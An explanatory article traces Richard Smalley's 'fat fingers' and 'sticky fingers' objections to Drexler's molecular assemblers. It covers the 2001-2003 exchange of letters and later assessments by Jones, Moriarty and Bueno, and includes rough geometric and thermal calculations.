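# Richard Smalley's "fat fingers" objection to molecular assemblers

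## The assembler proposal and Smalley's objection, up to 2001

A molecular assembler is a proposed machine that would build things by setting reactive molecules in exact positions. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that it cannot work because it would need a separate "finger" to steer each of the many atoms in a chemical reaction. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would not all fit into the space where the reaction happens, which is about one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across.

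Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. He raised it at a conference in 1996, repeated it in interviews over the next few years, and published the best-known version in *Scientific American* in September 2001. The versions differ in how many atoms he counted and in how much he thought the argument ruled out.

### The two men and the machine

Smalley worked at Rice University in Houston and shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a ball-shaped molecule of sixty carbon atoms. That same year, according to his official biography, he became director of Rice's new Center for Nanoscale Science and Technology. He too wanted atomically perfect materials. The dream, he said in MIT Technology Review's *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (1999), was "to make it perfect down to the last atom". He objected to one proposed way of doing this.

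That proposal came from K. Eric Drexler, who defined assemblers as devices that guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. He sketched the idea in a 1981 paper, popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked it out in the technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). Drexler took a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology at MIT in 1991 and, according to *Chemical & Engineering News*, cofounded and chaired the Foresight Institute, a group that promoted the field.

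Drexler's allies Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe the robot arm from his book *Nanosystems*. It would be 100 nanometres long and 30 nanometres thick, and contain about four million atoms. The arm would press a molecular fragment against a growing workpiece so that a bond formed at one chosen place and not at the place next to it, and control signals would then direct it to the next spot. Making bonds by mechanically moving the reacting parts together is called mechanosynthesis. Drexler calculated that such an arm would miss the chosen end of a double bond between two carbon atoms possibly once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts.

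Popular accounts drew a simpler picture. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes an arm that sweeps back and forth "adding and withdrawing atoms from a surface" to make any structure the computer specifies. Drexler had already rejected the idea that assemblers could build anything. Freitas and Merkle point to his statement in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". They also concede that a section heading in the same book uses the phrase "universal assembler", which Smalley took up.

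### What happens in the last nanometre

Smalley's argument concerns the gap between the tip and the workpiece. The reaction site is the small region whose atoms take part when a bond forms or breaks. Each atom there can move in three independent directions, so it has three degrees of freedom, and *n* atoms have 3*n*.

Chemists picture the energy of the whole group as a landscape spread over those 3*n* dimensions. Stable arrangements of the atoms lie in valleys. A reaction is a path out of one valley, over a pass and into another, and the path that leads to a given product is that product's reaction coordinate. There are usually several passes. A carbon atom lowered towards a surface may bond where the operator wants it, bond one atom further along, or pull a hydrogen atom off a neighbour, and each of these outcomes has its own valley. A chemist can more or less draw the landscape for two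 or three atoms, but nobody can draw the 45-dimensional landscape for fifteen.

### Three versions and a moving number

The earliest of the main versions comes from Smalley's introductory remarks to a Welch Foundation chemistry conference, "Chemistry on the Nanometer Scale", which Freitas and Merkle date to 1996. Eugene Leitl (1997) copied the central passage into a mailing-list thread, "Re: Smalley's Objection to MNT feasibility" (MNT is molecular nanotechnology). Smalley described a reaction as having 10 to 30 dimensions, three for each atom near the reaction site. He granted that the robot picture "almost certainly will work" on any scale above one nanometre. But he argued that inside the last cubic nanometre, a "completely universal" assembler would have to control every atom within a few bond lengths to guarantee that the reaction gave only the desired product. He said the site had no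 room for both the product's atoms and the fingers needed to control them.

Leitl read Smalley's objection as a problem of control, in which too many things move in too many directions, with "coarse handles attached only to a few of them". Heat and poor aim were separate concerns, and a builder could at least cool the machine.

"Completely universal" is a very strong condition, as Merkle showed in the introduction to a 1997 paper on assemblers that work only with hydrocarbons. If one atom is bonded to three neighbours, and each of the four can be any of about a hundred elements, a universal machine might have to produce 100<sup>4</sup>, or a hundred million, local arrangements of this kind alone. If only carbon and hydrogen are allowed, the same crude count gives 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16. According to Merkle, Smalley held that a small set of tools could never catalyse all the reactions for so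 wide a range, and that success would take a great many custom-made catalysts. But Smalley had also said that most interesting stable structures "can probably be made one way or another". At this stage, then, he was putting a fairly loose limit on what an assembler could make, which hardly supports the claim that no assembler could build anything.

In November 1997 Smalley gave the keynote address at the Foresight Institute's conference in Palo Alto, to an audience of 325. He then gave the *Los Angeles Times* an interview, which David Pescovitz published as *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. In this version the fingers are both fat and sticky, but Smalley explains the fatness slightly differently. He says a robot that places atoms needs fingers "smaller than the bricks you're putting in", and no finger made of atoms can be smaller than an atom. Taken literally, this argument is weaker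 than the Welch version, because a thick finger can evidently move a single atom. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer positioned single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), an instrument that images and alters a surface using a tiny current between the surface and a probe. The probe is far thicker than an atom. They were sliding atoms across metal, which is much easier than making a chosen bond, and crowding among many fingers could still be a problem for an assembler.

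Smalley went on to the crowding. Some 10 or 20 atoms near the site are critically involved in a reaction, he told Pescovitz, each with three directions to move in, "and you have to control every one of those 60". He compared it to love: nobody makes a boy and a girl fall for each other by pushing them together. Then he described a way out. The finger cannot build with atoms by itself, he said, but put a catalyst or an enzyme at the end of it "and then I think you can do it". (A catalyst is a substance that speeds or steers a reaction without being used up, and enzymes are the catalysts of living cells.)

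That is a large concession, since it means a robot arm with a suitable molecule on its tip could work. Smalley's remaining doubt in the interview was about size. If an assembler fills a cubic centimetre rather than a cubic micron, billions of them will not fit in a coffee cup, and a cupful working atom by atom would need years to make anything. Forrest Bishop (1997), writing in the same mailing-list thread as Leitl, also gave size as Smalley's latest complaint, after a conference panel at which Smalley and Merkle had debated the matter. Bishop added that the Welch lecture turns to catalysis in the section after the passage about fingers, so Smalley may have had this solution in mind from the start.

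Smalley's count of the atoms involved varied. In early 1999, according to MIT Technology Review, he said the robot would have to control each of "a dozen or so" neighbouring atoms. In *Science* in November 2000, as Freitas and Merkle quote him, he described chemistry as the concerted motion of at least ten atoms.

The article that most people remember is Smalley's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*, which was devoted to nanotechnology. On how soon the world would see Drexler's robots, Smalley wrote, "The simple answer is never." He now put the number of atoms involved at five to 15, moving in what he described as a three-dimensional waltz. He explained that the electrons that bind atoms together do not belong to each bond separately, and that their behaviour depends on the exact position and identity of every atom nearby. He argued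 that an arm inserting one atom must therefore manage all the others, and that the arms needed to do so will not fit. The physicist Richard Feynman had said in 1959 that there was plenty of room at the bottom, but Smalley replied that there was not that much room.

Hal Finney (2001) posted long excerpts from the article as soon as his copy arrived, and told his readers that it held nothing really new for anyone who knew Smalley's criticisms. That is true of Smalley's reasoning, but his conclusion had become much stronger. In 1996 he had considered the problem fatal to a completely universal assembler, and in 1997 he had allowed that a catalyst at the fingertip could get round it. By 2001 he was calling the problem "fundamental" and unavoidable, and using it to argue against self-replicating mechanical nanobots as such. There was no new measurement or calculation between the earlier position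 and the later one. Smalley was also still aware of catalysts, since he told Paul Preuss in *Nanosecrets of Everyday Things*, a Berkeley Lab article from the same autumn, that molecular assemblers had long existed and that "we call them catalysts."

### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the 2001 argument runs as follows.

1. Whether a bond forms, and which one, depends on all the atoms nearby and not only on the two that join.
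2. So an assembler that is to make the intended product every time must control all of those atoms.
3. To control an atom, the assembler needs a finger for that atom.
4. Fingers consist of atoms, so there is a limit to how thin they can be.
5. The reaction site is about one nanometre on a side, and that many fingers will not fit in it.

Much of Smalley's objection is beyond dispute. It is textbook chemistry that a bond is sensitive to its surroundings, and fingers built from any material would consist of atoms. The lack of room follows from arithmetic once someone has fixed the number of fingers.

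The demand for control is harder to assess because the word has two senses. It can mean that the atoms all end up where the designer wants them. Any method of manufacture has to achieve this, and Smalley was right that it is difficult. Control can also mean holding each atom and steering it along its path, which ordinary chemistry does not require. A chemist who mixes two solutions in a flask holds no atoms, yet in a good reaction nearly every pair of molecules that reacts gives the right product. Smalley's article opens with a reaction of this kind.

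Smalley's argument gets from one sense to the other by claiming that each atom needs its own finger, and his conclusion depends on that claim. Without it, there is no crowd of fingers to fit into the cubic nanometre. Yet Smalley hardly defended it. In the 2001 article he introduces it as an imagined reply from the reader ("No problem, you say"), who proposes an extra arm for every atom, and he then shows that the extra arms will not fit. He does not show that a controlled reaction requires an arm for every atom, and his own 1997 remark about an enzyme on the fingertip implies that it does not, because an enzyme governs the motion of many atoms without an arm for each. Drexler later denied that he had ever proposed such fingers.

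### Fifteen fingers in a cubic nanometre

If an assembler did need one finger per atom, Smalley's geometry would be sound, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Let each finger end in a small, stiff cage of carbon atoms 0.55 nanometres across, somewhat smaller than a buckminsterfullerene ball. The cage takes up a cube of 0.55<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.166 cubic nanometres. Fifteen of them need 15 × 0.166, roughly 2.5 cubic nanometres, and the site offers one. The same sum for each of the three main versions, at three degrees of freedom per atom, comes out like this:

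| Version | Atoms | Degrees of freedom | Space for the fingertips (nm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch lecture, 1996 | 3 to 10 | 10 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| *Los Angeles Times*, 1997 | 10 to 20 | 30 to 60 | 1.7 to 3.3 |
| *Scientific American*, 2001 | 5 to 15 | 15 to 45 | 0.8 to 2.5 |

The fingertips barely fit at the lowest counts. Five would leave about a sixth of the site for the atoms that have to react.

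Counting atoms gives much the same result as measuring volumes. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* estimates that a molecular part of one cubic nanometre contains about a hundred atoms. If fifteen of them are reacting, 85 remain to make fifteen fingers. Each finger then has fewer than six atoms, which is very few for building a stiff handle.

The calculation is crude and could err in either direction. Round tips packed as tightly as spheres allow would need about 1.8 cubic nanometres rather than 2.5, and a tip could sit partly outside the site and reach in with only its last atom. But each tip also needs an arm behind it. Drexler's arm was 30 nanometres thick, and fifteen of them could hardly fit around a single nanometre unless each narrowed to a long, thin and probably wobbly point. On balance, the fingers do not fit, except perhaps at the very bottom of Smalley's range.

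### Sticky fingers and the self-replicating nanobot

The companion "sticky fingers" problem is that the atoms of the fingertip will bond to the atom they carry, so that, according to Smalley, it will "often" be impossible to release it at the right spot. He called this problem fundamental too, although "often" leaves open that release would work for some combinations of tip and atom.

Smalley used both problems to argue that assemblers could not copy themselves. He imagined an assembler that placed up to a billion atoms a second. Even at that rate, it would need some nineteen million years to put together twelve grams of carbon, so assemblers could make useful amounts of anything only if they first copied themselves in enormous numbers. People feared that this copying would get out of control. If an assembler cannot put atoms where they are needed, it cannot build another assembler, which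 rules out both large-scale production and runaway copying.

Smalley was campaigning at the time for the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, and wanted to rule out the danger. In a government report on the social implications of nanotechnology, he called such nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy", as the Foresight Institute noted in *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*. He had said in 2000 that the nightmare should not "scare us away from nanotechnology". Drexler later quoted this remark back to him as a sign that he feared for research funding. The motive does not weaken Smalley's argument, but it may help explain why his qualified doubt about universal assemblers had become "never".

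The finger problems are an odd argument against self-replication. As Freitas and Merkle observe, both are objections to mechanosynthesis, and a machine could copy itself by other means. Living cells do, and Smalley had told Pescovitz that every cell is "chock-full of nanomachines of molecular perfection". In his 2001 sentence, Smalley ruled out only "self-replicating, *mechanical* nanobots", and the finger problems apply only to the "mechanical" part.

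## Drexler's reply and the exchange of letters, 2001 to 2003

Drexler replied that his designs contain no such fingers, because bonds already hold a molecule's atoms together. His assembler would move a whole reactive molecule and control only where and at what angle it meets the workpiece. In an open letter to Smalley dated 16 April 2003, Drexler called the manipulators Smalley had described "Smalley fingers" and wrote that they "solve no problems and thus appear in no proposals".

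### How one tool makes a bond

The essay *Sweating the small stuff* compares an assembler with a robot on a production line. A conveyor belt brings parts, each on its own handle, to the robot's arm. The arm grips a handle, plugs the part into the workpiece and puts the empty handle back on the belt. In a molecular assembler, the part would be a few atoms, and a chemical reaction at one chosen site would move them from the handle to the workpiece.

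Ralph Merkle and S. P. Walch worked out a reaction of this kind in 1998 with standard quantum chemistry, and Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* gives the steps. The tool ends in a carbene, a carbon atom with fewer bonds than carbon normally forms, which makes it very reactive. The arm lowers the carbene onto a pair of bonded carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and the carbene inserts itself between them. According to the calculation, this step has no energy barrier. A double bond still joins the inserted carbon to the tool. The arm turns the tool 90 degrees to break half of that bond, then pulls away to break the other half, leaving a single carbon atom on the surface.

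The arm makes only three movements: an approach, a twist and a pull. A rigid tool has six degrees of freedom, three of position and three of rotation, whereas the fifteen atoms in Smalley's largest 2001 count have 45. The arm therefore sets about six of the 45. The other 39 or so change on their own as the atoms move toward lower energy from wherever the tool has put them. The designer must find a tool and an approach from which the easiest path to lower energy leads to the right product.

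Bonds also hold atoms firmly. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives the stiffness of a single carbon-carbon bond as 440 newtons per metre (N/m), against about 10 N/m for a typical nanometre-scale part made of diamond-like material. An extra finger of that material would add little to the grip of an atom's existing bonds. The comparison somewhat overstates the bonds' advantage, because they bend sideways more easily than they stretch.

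### How far heat moves the tool

A tool that controls only place and angle has to get them right, and heat keeps every tool trembling. The size of the tremble follows from treating the tool as a spring. Displacing it by a distance *x* takes an energy of ½k<sub>s</sub>*x*², where k<sub>s</sub> is the stiffness. Heat supplies an average of ½kT in each direction, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Setting the two equal gives the standard deviation of the tool's position:

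σ = √(kT/k<sub>s</sub>)

At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, kT is 4.14 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. With a stiffness of 10 N/m, the typical error σ is 2.0 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres, or 0.02 nanometres. This is about an eighth of the length of a carbon-carbon bond, which is 0.154 nanometres. Cooling the machine with liquid nitrogen halves the error.

How often the tool would hit the wrong atom is harder to calculate, because it depends on how the particular reaction behaves between two neighbouring atoms, which the formula does not cover. If the tool reacts with whichever atom is nearer, it goes wrong whenever it strays past the midpoint between them. The midpoint is 3.8 standard deviations away, so this happens about once in 13,000 attempts. If the tool has to be right over the wrong atom to react there, it must bend far enough to require an energy of about 29 times kT, and the odds drop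 to roughly four in 10<sup>13</sup>.

More stiffness helps in both cases. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler explains that the arms are "thick and stubby" for this reason, and puts the achievable error rate at one in a trillion. But thickness can be a problem near the reaction site. In *Nanomedicine* (1999), Freitas had listed "steric tool hindrance", the cone of space that a tool tip takes up, as a design problem. He proposed stiffer tools or tools with several tips, working in a vacuum. Drexler's allies therefore knew that even one finger could be too fat, but they considered this an engineering problem.

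### What Drexler had actually proposed

Drexler told Smalley that he had always proposed building structures by positioning reactive molecules, "not by manipulating individual atoms". His writings mostly support this claim.

*Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981), the paper that began the field, described molecular machinery that would position reactive groups with atomic precision. Protein machines would come first and build tougher successors, with "mechanical arms wielding molecular tools". A chemist often needs an elaborate strategy to break one particular bond in a large molecule, but Drexler argued that a machine could select it "on the basis of position alone". The paper describes no fingers, but it claims that protein tools could "control the chemical environment of a reaction site completely", which is rather close to the complete control that Smalley later declared impossible.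 Drexler apparently expected this control to come from the chemistry of the tool, as it does in an enzyme.

Drexler's popular book, *Engines Of Creation*, is more ambiguous. In it, Drexler promised that assemblers would "place atoms in almost any reasonable arrangement". He described the machine, in a passage Freitas and Merkle reproduce, as having an arm that moves pieces into place "Atom by atom (or group by group)". A reader could easily imagine a hand picking up loose atoms, and Smalley was not the first to do so. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) had described assemblers as building things "a single atom at a time".

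Yet the same book describes assemblers that use reactive molecules as "tools" and add a few atoms at a time, much as enzymes do. The machine has one stubby arm, a hundred atoms long, with a device for changing the molecular tool at its tip. A version that could copy itself would probably have several arms, but Drexler meant the extra ones to build and to hold workpieces, not to steer the individual atoms in a reaction.

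*Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, has a chapter on mechanosynthesis. It covers the reactive species that a tool might carry, including carbenes, and other chapters cover placement errors and stiff manipulators. According to Freitas and Merkle, the reactions that Drexler discusses there generally need a single "finger", meaning a probe tip with a reactive end.

Drexler was right that he had never proposed a finger for each atom, but his phrase about not manipulating individual atoms goes too far. The carbene tool places one carbon atom, and *Nanomedicine* describes another tool that pulls a single chosen hydrogen atom off a surface. These tools handle single atoms, but they do not hold the neighbouring atoms, whose own bonds keep them in place.

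### The rebuttal of 2001 and its fuller form

The first organised answer came from the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM), where Drexler was a research fellow. Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American* announced two replies, one to Smalley and one to the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. Davis (2001), in *nanotech and self-replication discussion*, shared the news with a mailing list on 17 December, three months after Smalley's article. Drexler and seven co-authors wrote the reply to Smalley, "A Debate About Assemblers". Two of the co-authors, Freitas and Merkle, set out the case more fully in their 2004 book.

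Freitas and Merkle begin with the number of fingers a reaction needs. They point out that reactions often involve fewer than five reactants, and frequently only two. If one reactant is fixed to a surface, a single finger can bring up the other, as Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had already done with an STM. This is a good answer to Smalley, but not quite for the reason they give. They count reactants, whereas Smalley's five to 15 were atoms, and one reactant can contain many atoms. The argument works only if bonds hold the atoms within each reactant together, which is Drexler's point.

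One tool is not always enough. Merkle had proposed reactions in which two, three or even four tools each hold one reactant. This brings back some crowding, but the number of tools rises with the number of reactants, not the number of atoms. If each fingertip fills 0.166 cubic nanometres, as in the earlier estimate, four fill about two-thirds of a cubic nanometre. They would fit if the arms behind them taper enough not to collide.

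Freitas and Merkle also offer a fallback, in which ordinary chemistry could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk and the assembler would only have to join them. They note that "atomically precise" describes the product, not how it is made, and compare this approach with the ribosome, which makes proteins in living cells by linking amino acids in the order a genetic message specifies. Every atom in the chain ends up bonded in the right place, although nothing has gripped the atoms individually.

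The ribosome disproves any general claim that controlled synthesis needs a finger for each atom. It is weaker evidence that Drexler's machine would work, because a ribosome operates in water and forms the same kind of link each time. Drexler had also written in *Engines of Creation* that ribosomes can build only "the loose folds of a protein".

### The letters of 2003

By July, Smalley had promised a response to the April letter but had not sent one. Drexler wrote again in *Toward closure* (2003), explaining that the goal was to control where each atom ends up in the product, not to grab all the neighbouring atoms at once. Smalley had blurred this distinction in his 2001 article.

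Drexler also suggested that Smalley had "apparently" retracted his objection, citing a March 2003 talk in which Smalley said that the ultimate nanotechnology builds "one atom at a time". This is weak evidence, since the phrase can describe a perfect product as easily as a method of making it. Drexler had particular reason to be careful, because critics had interpreted his own phrases about placing atoms the same way he interpreted Smalley's.

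On 1 December 2003, the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* (C&EN) printed the April letter with three new ones. Smalley apologised if he had misrepresented Drexler, but extended the objection from single atoms to whole molecules. Each incoming molecule has several atoms that might go astray, he argued, so "even more fingers will be needed". That conclusion follows only if atoms that are already bonded still need holding. Drexler had denied that they do, and Smalley gave no reason to think otherwise.

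Smalley then asked what an assembler would use in place of fingers. He agreed that one using something like an enzyme or a ribosome could "do precise chemistry". But he said that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they cannot build anything unstable in water, and he noted that living things make no steel or silicon crystals. He wanted to hear about any enzyme-like chemistry Drexler had in mind that worked without water.

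Smalley was wrong that enzymes need water to work. As the Foresight Institute pointed out, A. Zaks and A. M. Klibanov had reported in 1984 that enzymes can work in organic solvents with no water present, and some even act on vapours. This does not show that enzyme-like tools could build silicon or diamond. In a statement in the Foresight Institute's *CRN*, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology took Drexler's side but admitted that "no one knows the limits of such a system".

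Drexler's second letter in the magazine described what he called machine-phase chemistry. In his factories, conveyors and positioning devices would bring reacting molecules together, instead of the solvent and random thermal motion that do so in a flask, so most molecules that might react wrongly would never meet. Other chemical groups, fixed next to the reactive one, could imitate the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. The parts would vibrate against each other more than 10<sup>12</sup> times a second while the machine carried out perhaps a million steps a second, allowing about a million collisions per step, all at the best angle. Reacting atoms would need no fingers to hold them, he argued, because they "stay bonded to neighbors". He made these claims for "suitably chosen reactants" and wrote that where conditions would give the wrong product, one must change the conditions or choose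 something else to make.

In the closing letter, Smalley dropped the argument about fingers. He now objected that a robot arm moves in only a few directions, whereas a reaction has to follow its reaction coordinate through a space of many dimensions. He agreed that two molecules will react if pushed together, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. To do better, he argued, the arm would need a large, elaborately shaped group of atoms, very like an enzyme, to activate and guide the molecules, and such a group would need a liquid.

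### What each man conceded

Drexler and Smalley each claimed concessions that the other had not quite made. Smalley called it "progress" that Drexler agreed Smalley fingers were impossible, but Drexler was conceding nothing, since he had never wanted them. Smalley also took Drexler to have said that assemblers would use something "like enzymes and ribosomes", when Drexler had said only that assemblers resemble enzymes and ribosomes in having no fingers. Smalley's guess was reasonable, because Drexler had often written about enzyme-like machines, but Drexler ruled out enzymes themselves in his reply. Finally, Smalley declared that Drexler "implicitly" agreed the idea could not work because he had not provided a working strategy, though Drexler plainly did not agree.

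Drexler did concede that some reactions would give the wrong product whatever the arm did, and that the designer would then have to look for an alternative. Smalley quoted that sentence back to him and based the short-list argument on it.

Smalley conceded that a suitable molecule on the end of an arm could do precise chemistry without a finger for every atom. The Foresight Institute announced that he "now concedes the central scientific issue", though he had said much the same to the *Los Angeles Times* in 1997. The concession defeats the claim that fingers are necessary, but Smalley had not accepted that such a tool could work without water or make more than a narrow range of things.

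### From lack of room to the short list

Smalley had worried about wrong products since the Welch lecture, where he blamed the lack of room for fingers. At the end of 2003 he still demanded the same control over reactions, but he now expected failure because he thought a simple tool could not select the right reaction, an objection that does not depend on the size of the fingers.

Drexler's reply fully answers the objection about lack of room. If bonds hold the atoms, the assembler needs only one or a few tools, and there is space for them. The reply only partly answers the objection about selectivity. Exact positioning keeps a reactive group away from distant atoms it should not touch, but does not by itself stop the group from reacting wrongly at the intended site, for example by pulling off a hydrogen atom when it should have formed a bond. To prevent such errors, Drexler relied on a good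 choice of reactants, and he pointed to the great variety of things that chemists already make, including metals, semiconductors and diamond. These successes are encouraging but not decisive, because a chemist can usually separate the product from the by-products afterwards, whereas an assembler's mistakes would stay in the workpiece.

Smalley's argument was no more complete. He never said how short the list was or named a proposed reaction that would fail. He also did not discuss the carbene reaction, though C&EN printed a diagram of a version of it with the letters.

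A short list of reactions might also be enough, because an assembler that made only diamond-like materials could reuse the same few. *Publications of Robert A. Freitas Jr* lists a 2008 paper by Freitas and Merkle, "A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis", whose title refers to a deliberately short list. It would be harder to make every reaction on the list reliable. *Engines of Creation* describes a hypothetical assembler of a million atoms. If a machine placed them one at a time and failed once in a hundred attempts, the finished assembler would contain about ten thousand mistakes, unless the machine could find and correct them as it worked.

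## How other specialists judged the objection after 2003

Two physicists outside both camps, Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, studied Drexler's proposal closely after the letters of 2003. They did not think Smalley had shown assemblers to be impossible, but they doubted that anyone could build them as Drexler described, because of heat, the behaviour of surfaces and the small number of suitable materials.

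### Jones and the missing knock-out punch

Jones's book *Soft Machines* recommends building nanomachines the way living cells do, from flexible molecules in water. He considered his views close to those of Drexler's critic George Whitesides, but he told his fellow sceptics that Smalley "did not deliver the knock-out punch that they were hoping for". A friend's class at the University of Pennsylvania had studied the debate, and an overwhelming majority of the students favoured Drexler. The vote shows only which side the students found more persuasive, and Jones did not think it removed the rational grounds for doubt.

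His own doubt at that point was about heat. He accepted Drexler's method of calculating how far heat moves a part, and its result for the robot arm. But the arm has no interlocking parts, whereas a factory needs gears and bearings that fit each other. An ordinary workshop can cut a one-inch piece to within a ten-thousandth of an inch, and the same relative accuracy in a part 10 nanometres across is 0.001 nanometres. In the earlier estimate, heat moved the tool by 0.02 nanometres, twenty times that tolerance. This movement shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the stiffness, so reducing it twentyfold would take 400 times the stiffness, or about 4,000 N/m, which is roughly nine times the stiffness of a carbon-carbon bond.

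A defender of Drexler replied in the comments that small parts can flex without wearing out, so they do not need such accuracy. He pointed to a bearing in *Nanosystems* whose gap could vary by 0.06 nanometres with little effect. Jones answered that the forces rise steeply once a fit becomes tight, and that nobody had simulated anything as complicated as a gearbox. This is a new objection about the machine's moving parts, not the reaction site.

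### Moriarty and the tip of unknown shape

Moriarty worked at the University of Nottingham, in a group that moves single molecules with scanning probes. In an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he said that Smalley raised some important criticisms but "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis". He also found Drexler's statement about not manipulating individual atoms misleading. He thought Drexler meant only that no computer would position the atoms one by one.

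Moriarty set out his own criticisms in letters to Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, who had asked him to expand on remarks he made at a public event. The exchange began with eight pages and grew to 56, which Jones published in January 2005. Jones wrote in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* that the first letter dealt mainly with a scheme by Robert Freitas for making a working molecular tool.

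A molecular tool needs a handle large enough for a microscope to hold. Freitas proposed letting carbon from a gas settle on the tool molecule and grow outward into a diamond crystal shaped like an upside-down pyramid. Moriarty doubted the crystal would take this shape, and Jones thought it probably would not. As an alternative, Freitas proposed pressing a broken probe tip onto the molecule until the two bonded, but he called the result an inferior tool because the position, orientation and number of molecules on the tip would be "poorly controlled".

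Drexler's reply to Smalley relies on starting each reaction from exactly the right position, which an operator cannot choose without knowing what is on the end of the probe. Smalley never raised this problem, because the fingers he imagined were too thick but otherwise worked as intended. It mostly affects making the first tools, however, since an assembler that already worked could presumably make better ones.

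### Two tools at one site

Moriarty did find one reaction in *Nanosystems* for which the fingers might be too fat. It uses two tools at once to pull a tightly bound hydrogen atom off a carbon atom. One tool bonds to the carbon from the side, which loosens the hydrogen, and the other bonds to the hydrogen and pulls it away. The tips have to be at right angles to each other, a few tenths of a nanometre apart.

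Hal Finney, commenting on the correspondence Jones had published, thought the tips would fit if neither was wider than it was long. Moriarty replied that real tips are rounded, and that even a radius of one nanometre would rule out the reaction as drawn.

A little geometry supports him, at least for a plain rounded tip. Treat the end of each tool as a sphere of radius *R*. Two spheres collide if their centres come closer than 2*R*. For tools at right angles, in the most favourable arrangement, the gap between the tip ends therefore cannot be smaller than

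(2 − √2)*R* ≈ 0.59*R*

Tips with a radius of one nanometre can get no closer to each other than 0.59 nanometres. If the reaction needs them to be 0.3 nanometres apart, their radius can be at most about 0.5 nanometres. A thin molecule sticking out a quarter of a nanometre from each tip would roughly double that limit, so Moriarty's one-nanometre tips might just be small enough.

Finney objected that Drexler was describing a mature technology, and that a critic would have to show that slender tips will never exist. Moriarty answered that surface physics limits a tip's shape whatever technology makes it. Both points seem fair. But a collision between two tools is very different from fifteen fingers in a cubic nanometre, and it could prevent only reactions that need more than one tool. According to Moriarty, Drexler responded that nothing about this reaction was fundamental and that another could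 replace it.

Jones summed up this style of reply as "if x doesn't work, then we'll just try y". He objected that each discarded system leaves the assembler with fewer things it can make.

### The best case for the fingers

The philosopher Otávio Bueno partly defended the "fat fingers" objection in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology* (2004). He interprets it as a *reductio*, which accepts an opponent's premise to show that it leads somewhere absurd. Drexler describes assembly as mechanical positioning. If mechanics has to supply all the control, then a mechanical part must hold each atom that could stray, and there is no room for so many parts. The control must therefore come from chemistry, and Drexler has to explain what that chemistry is.

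On this interpretation, Drexler's protest that he never proposed any fingers does not answer the objection, because Smalley did not believe in them either. As Bueno explains Smalley's view, moving whole molecules instead of atoms does not help, because each molecule brings more atoms that need controlling. This second version of the objection is therefore, if anything, the stronger one.

This is a better argument than the one Smalley published in *Scientific American*, and it explains why he turned from fingers to enzymes in the letters. But it shows only that mechanical motion is not enough on its own, and Drexler had never claimed that it was. He also relied on bonds and well-chosen reactants. Bueno thinks Drexler retreated from chemistry into mechanics in his second letter, but in that letter Drexler discussed substitutes for solvents and catalysts. He had also devoted a chapter of *Nanosystems*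 to the reactions.

Bueno also gives Smalley only limited support. He prefers Smalley's general demand for detectable laboratory results, but says this preference "does not establish the adequacy of Smalley's criticism". He expects most chemists to side with Smalley but gives no count.

### Surfaces that rearrange themselves

Drexler answered Smalley that bonds hold the neighbouring atoms in place, but this is less dependable at a surface. The outermost atoms of a crystal lack some neighbours, so they have unused "dangling" bonds. These raise the surface's energy, and the atoms often shift and bond to each other in a new pattern with fewer dangling bonds. Physicists call this reconstruction. A tool aimed according to the original pattern would encounter atoms that had moved and bonded to different neighbours.

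Phoenix wrote that if a surface reconstructs, the designer should "just choose a different surface". Moriarty asked in reply whether Phoenix realised how few surfaces do not reconstruct.

Diamond covered with hydrogen is one of the few surfaces whose atoms stay where they are, because the hydrogen uses up the spare bonds of the carbon underneath. Jones, in *Quotations for the week*, describes the basic cycle an assembler would need on such a surface. It would remove the hydrogen at one point, bond a building block there and, if necessary, cover the spot with hydrogen again, so only a tiny area would be bare at any time. Merkle had a similar rule that banned intermediate structures with many dangling bonds.

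Reconstruction is a better version of the "short list" argument. Smalley feared that atoms would go astray if nothing held them, and reconstruction is a known way this happens, which experimenters can check for each surface. But it doesn't support the claim that fingers are necessary, because a layer of hydrogen one atom thick holds the atoms in place, as Smalley wanted fingers to do, and takes up hardly any room.

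### How many materials are left

The choice of material narrows the list further. According to Jones, in *Bits and Atoms*, mechanosynthesis needs bonds that point in definite directions and snap into place, which corrects small errors in aim. This excludes metals. It also excludes ionic solids such as salt, whose bonds are less directional and whose charged surfaces are "pretty much impossible to get clean". That leaves carbon and its relatives in the periodic table, along with compounds of elements from nearby groups. Jones thought diamond was the best option.

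Phoenix objected that Drexler had analysed diamond because it was unusually difficult. Its atoms are packed tightly and each has many bonds to form, so other materials might be easier, and as far as Phoenix knew nobody had studied silicon carbide, cubic boron nitride or sapphire for the purpose. Moriarty asked if Phoenix knew how many reconstructions silicon carbide forms, and why a crystal of two elements should be easier to build than a crystal of one. Phoenix suggested that two-element crystals form only because their atoms have lower energy in the right places than in the wrong ones. He added that "we only have to find one" material that works.

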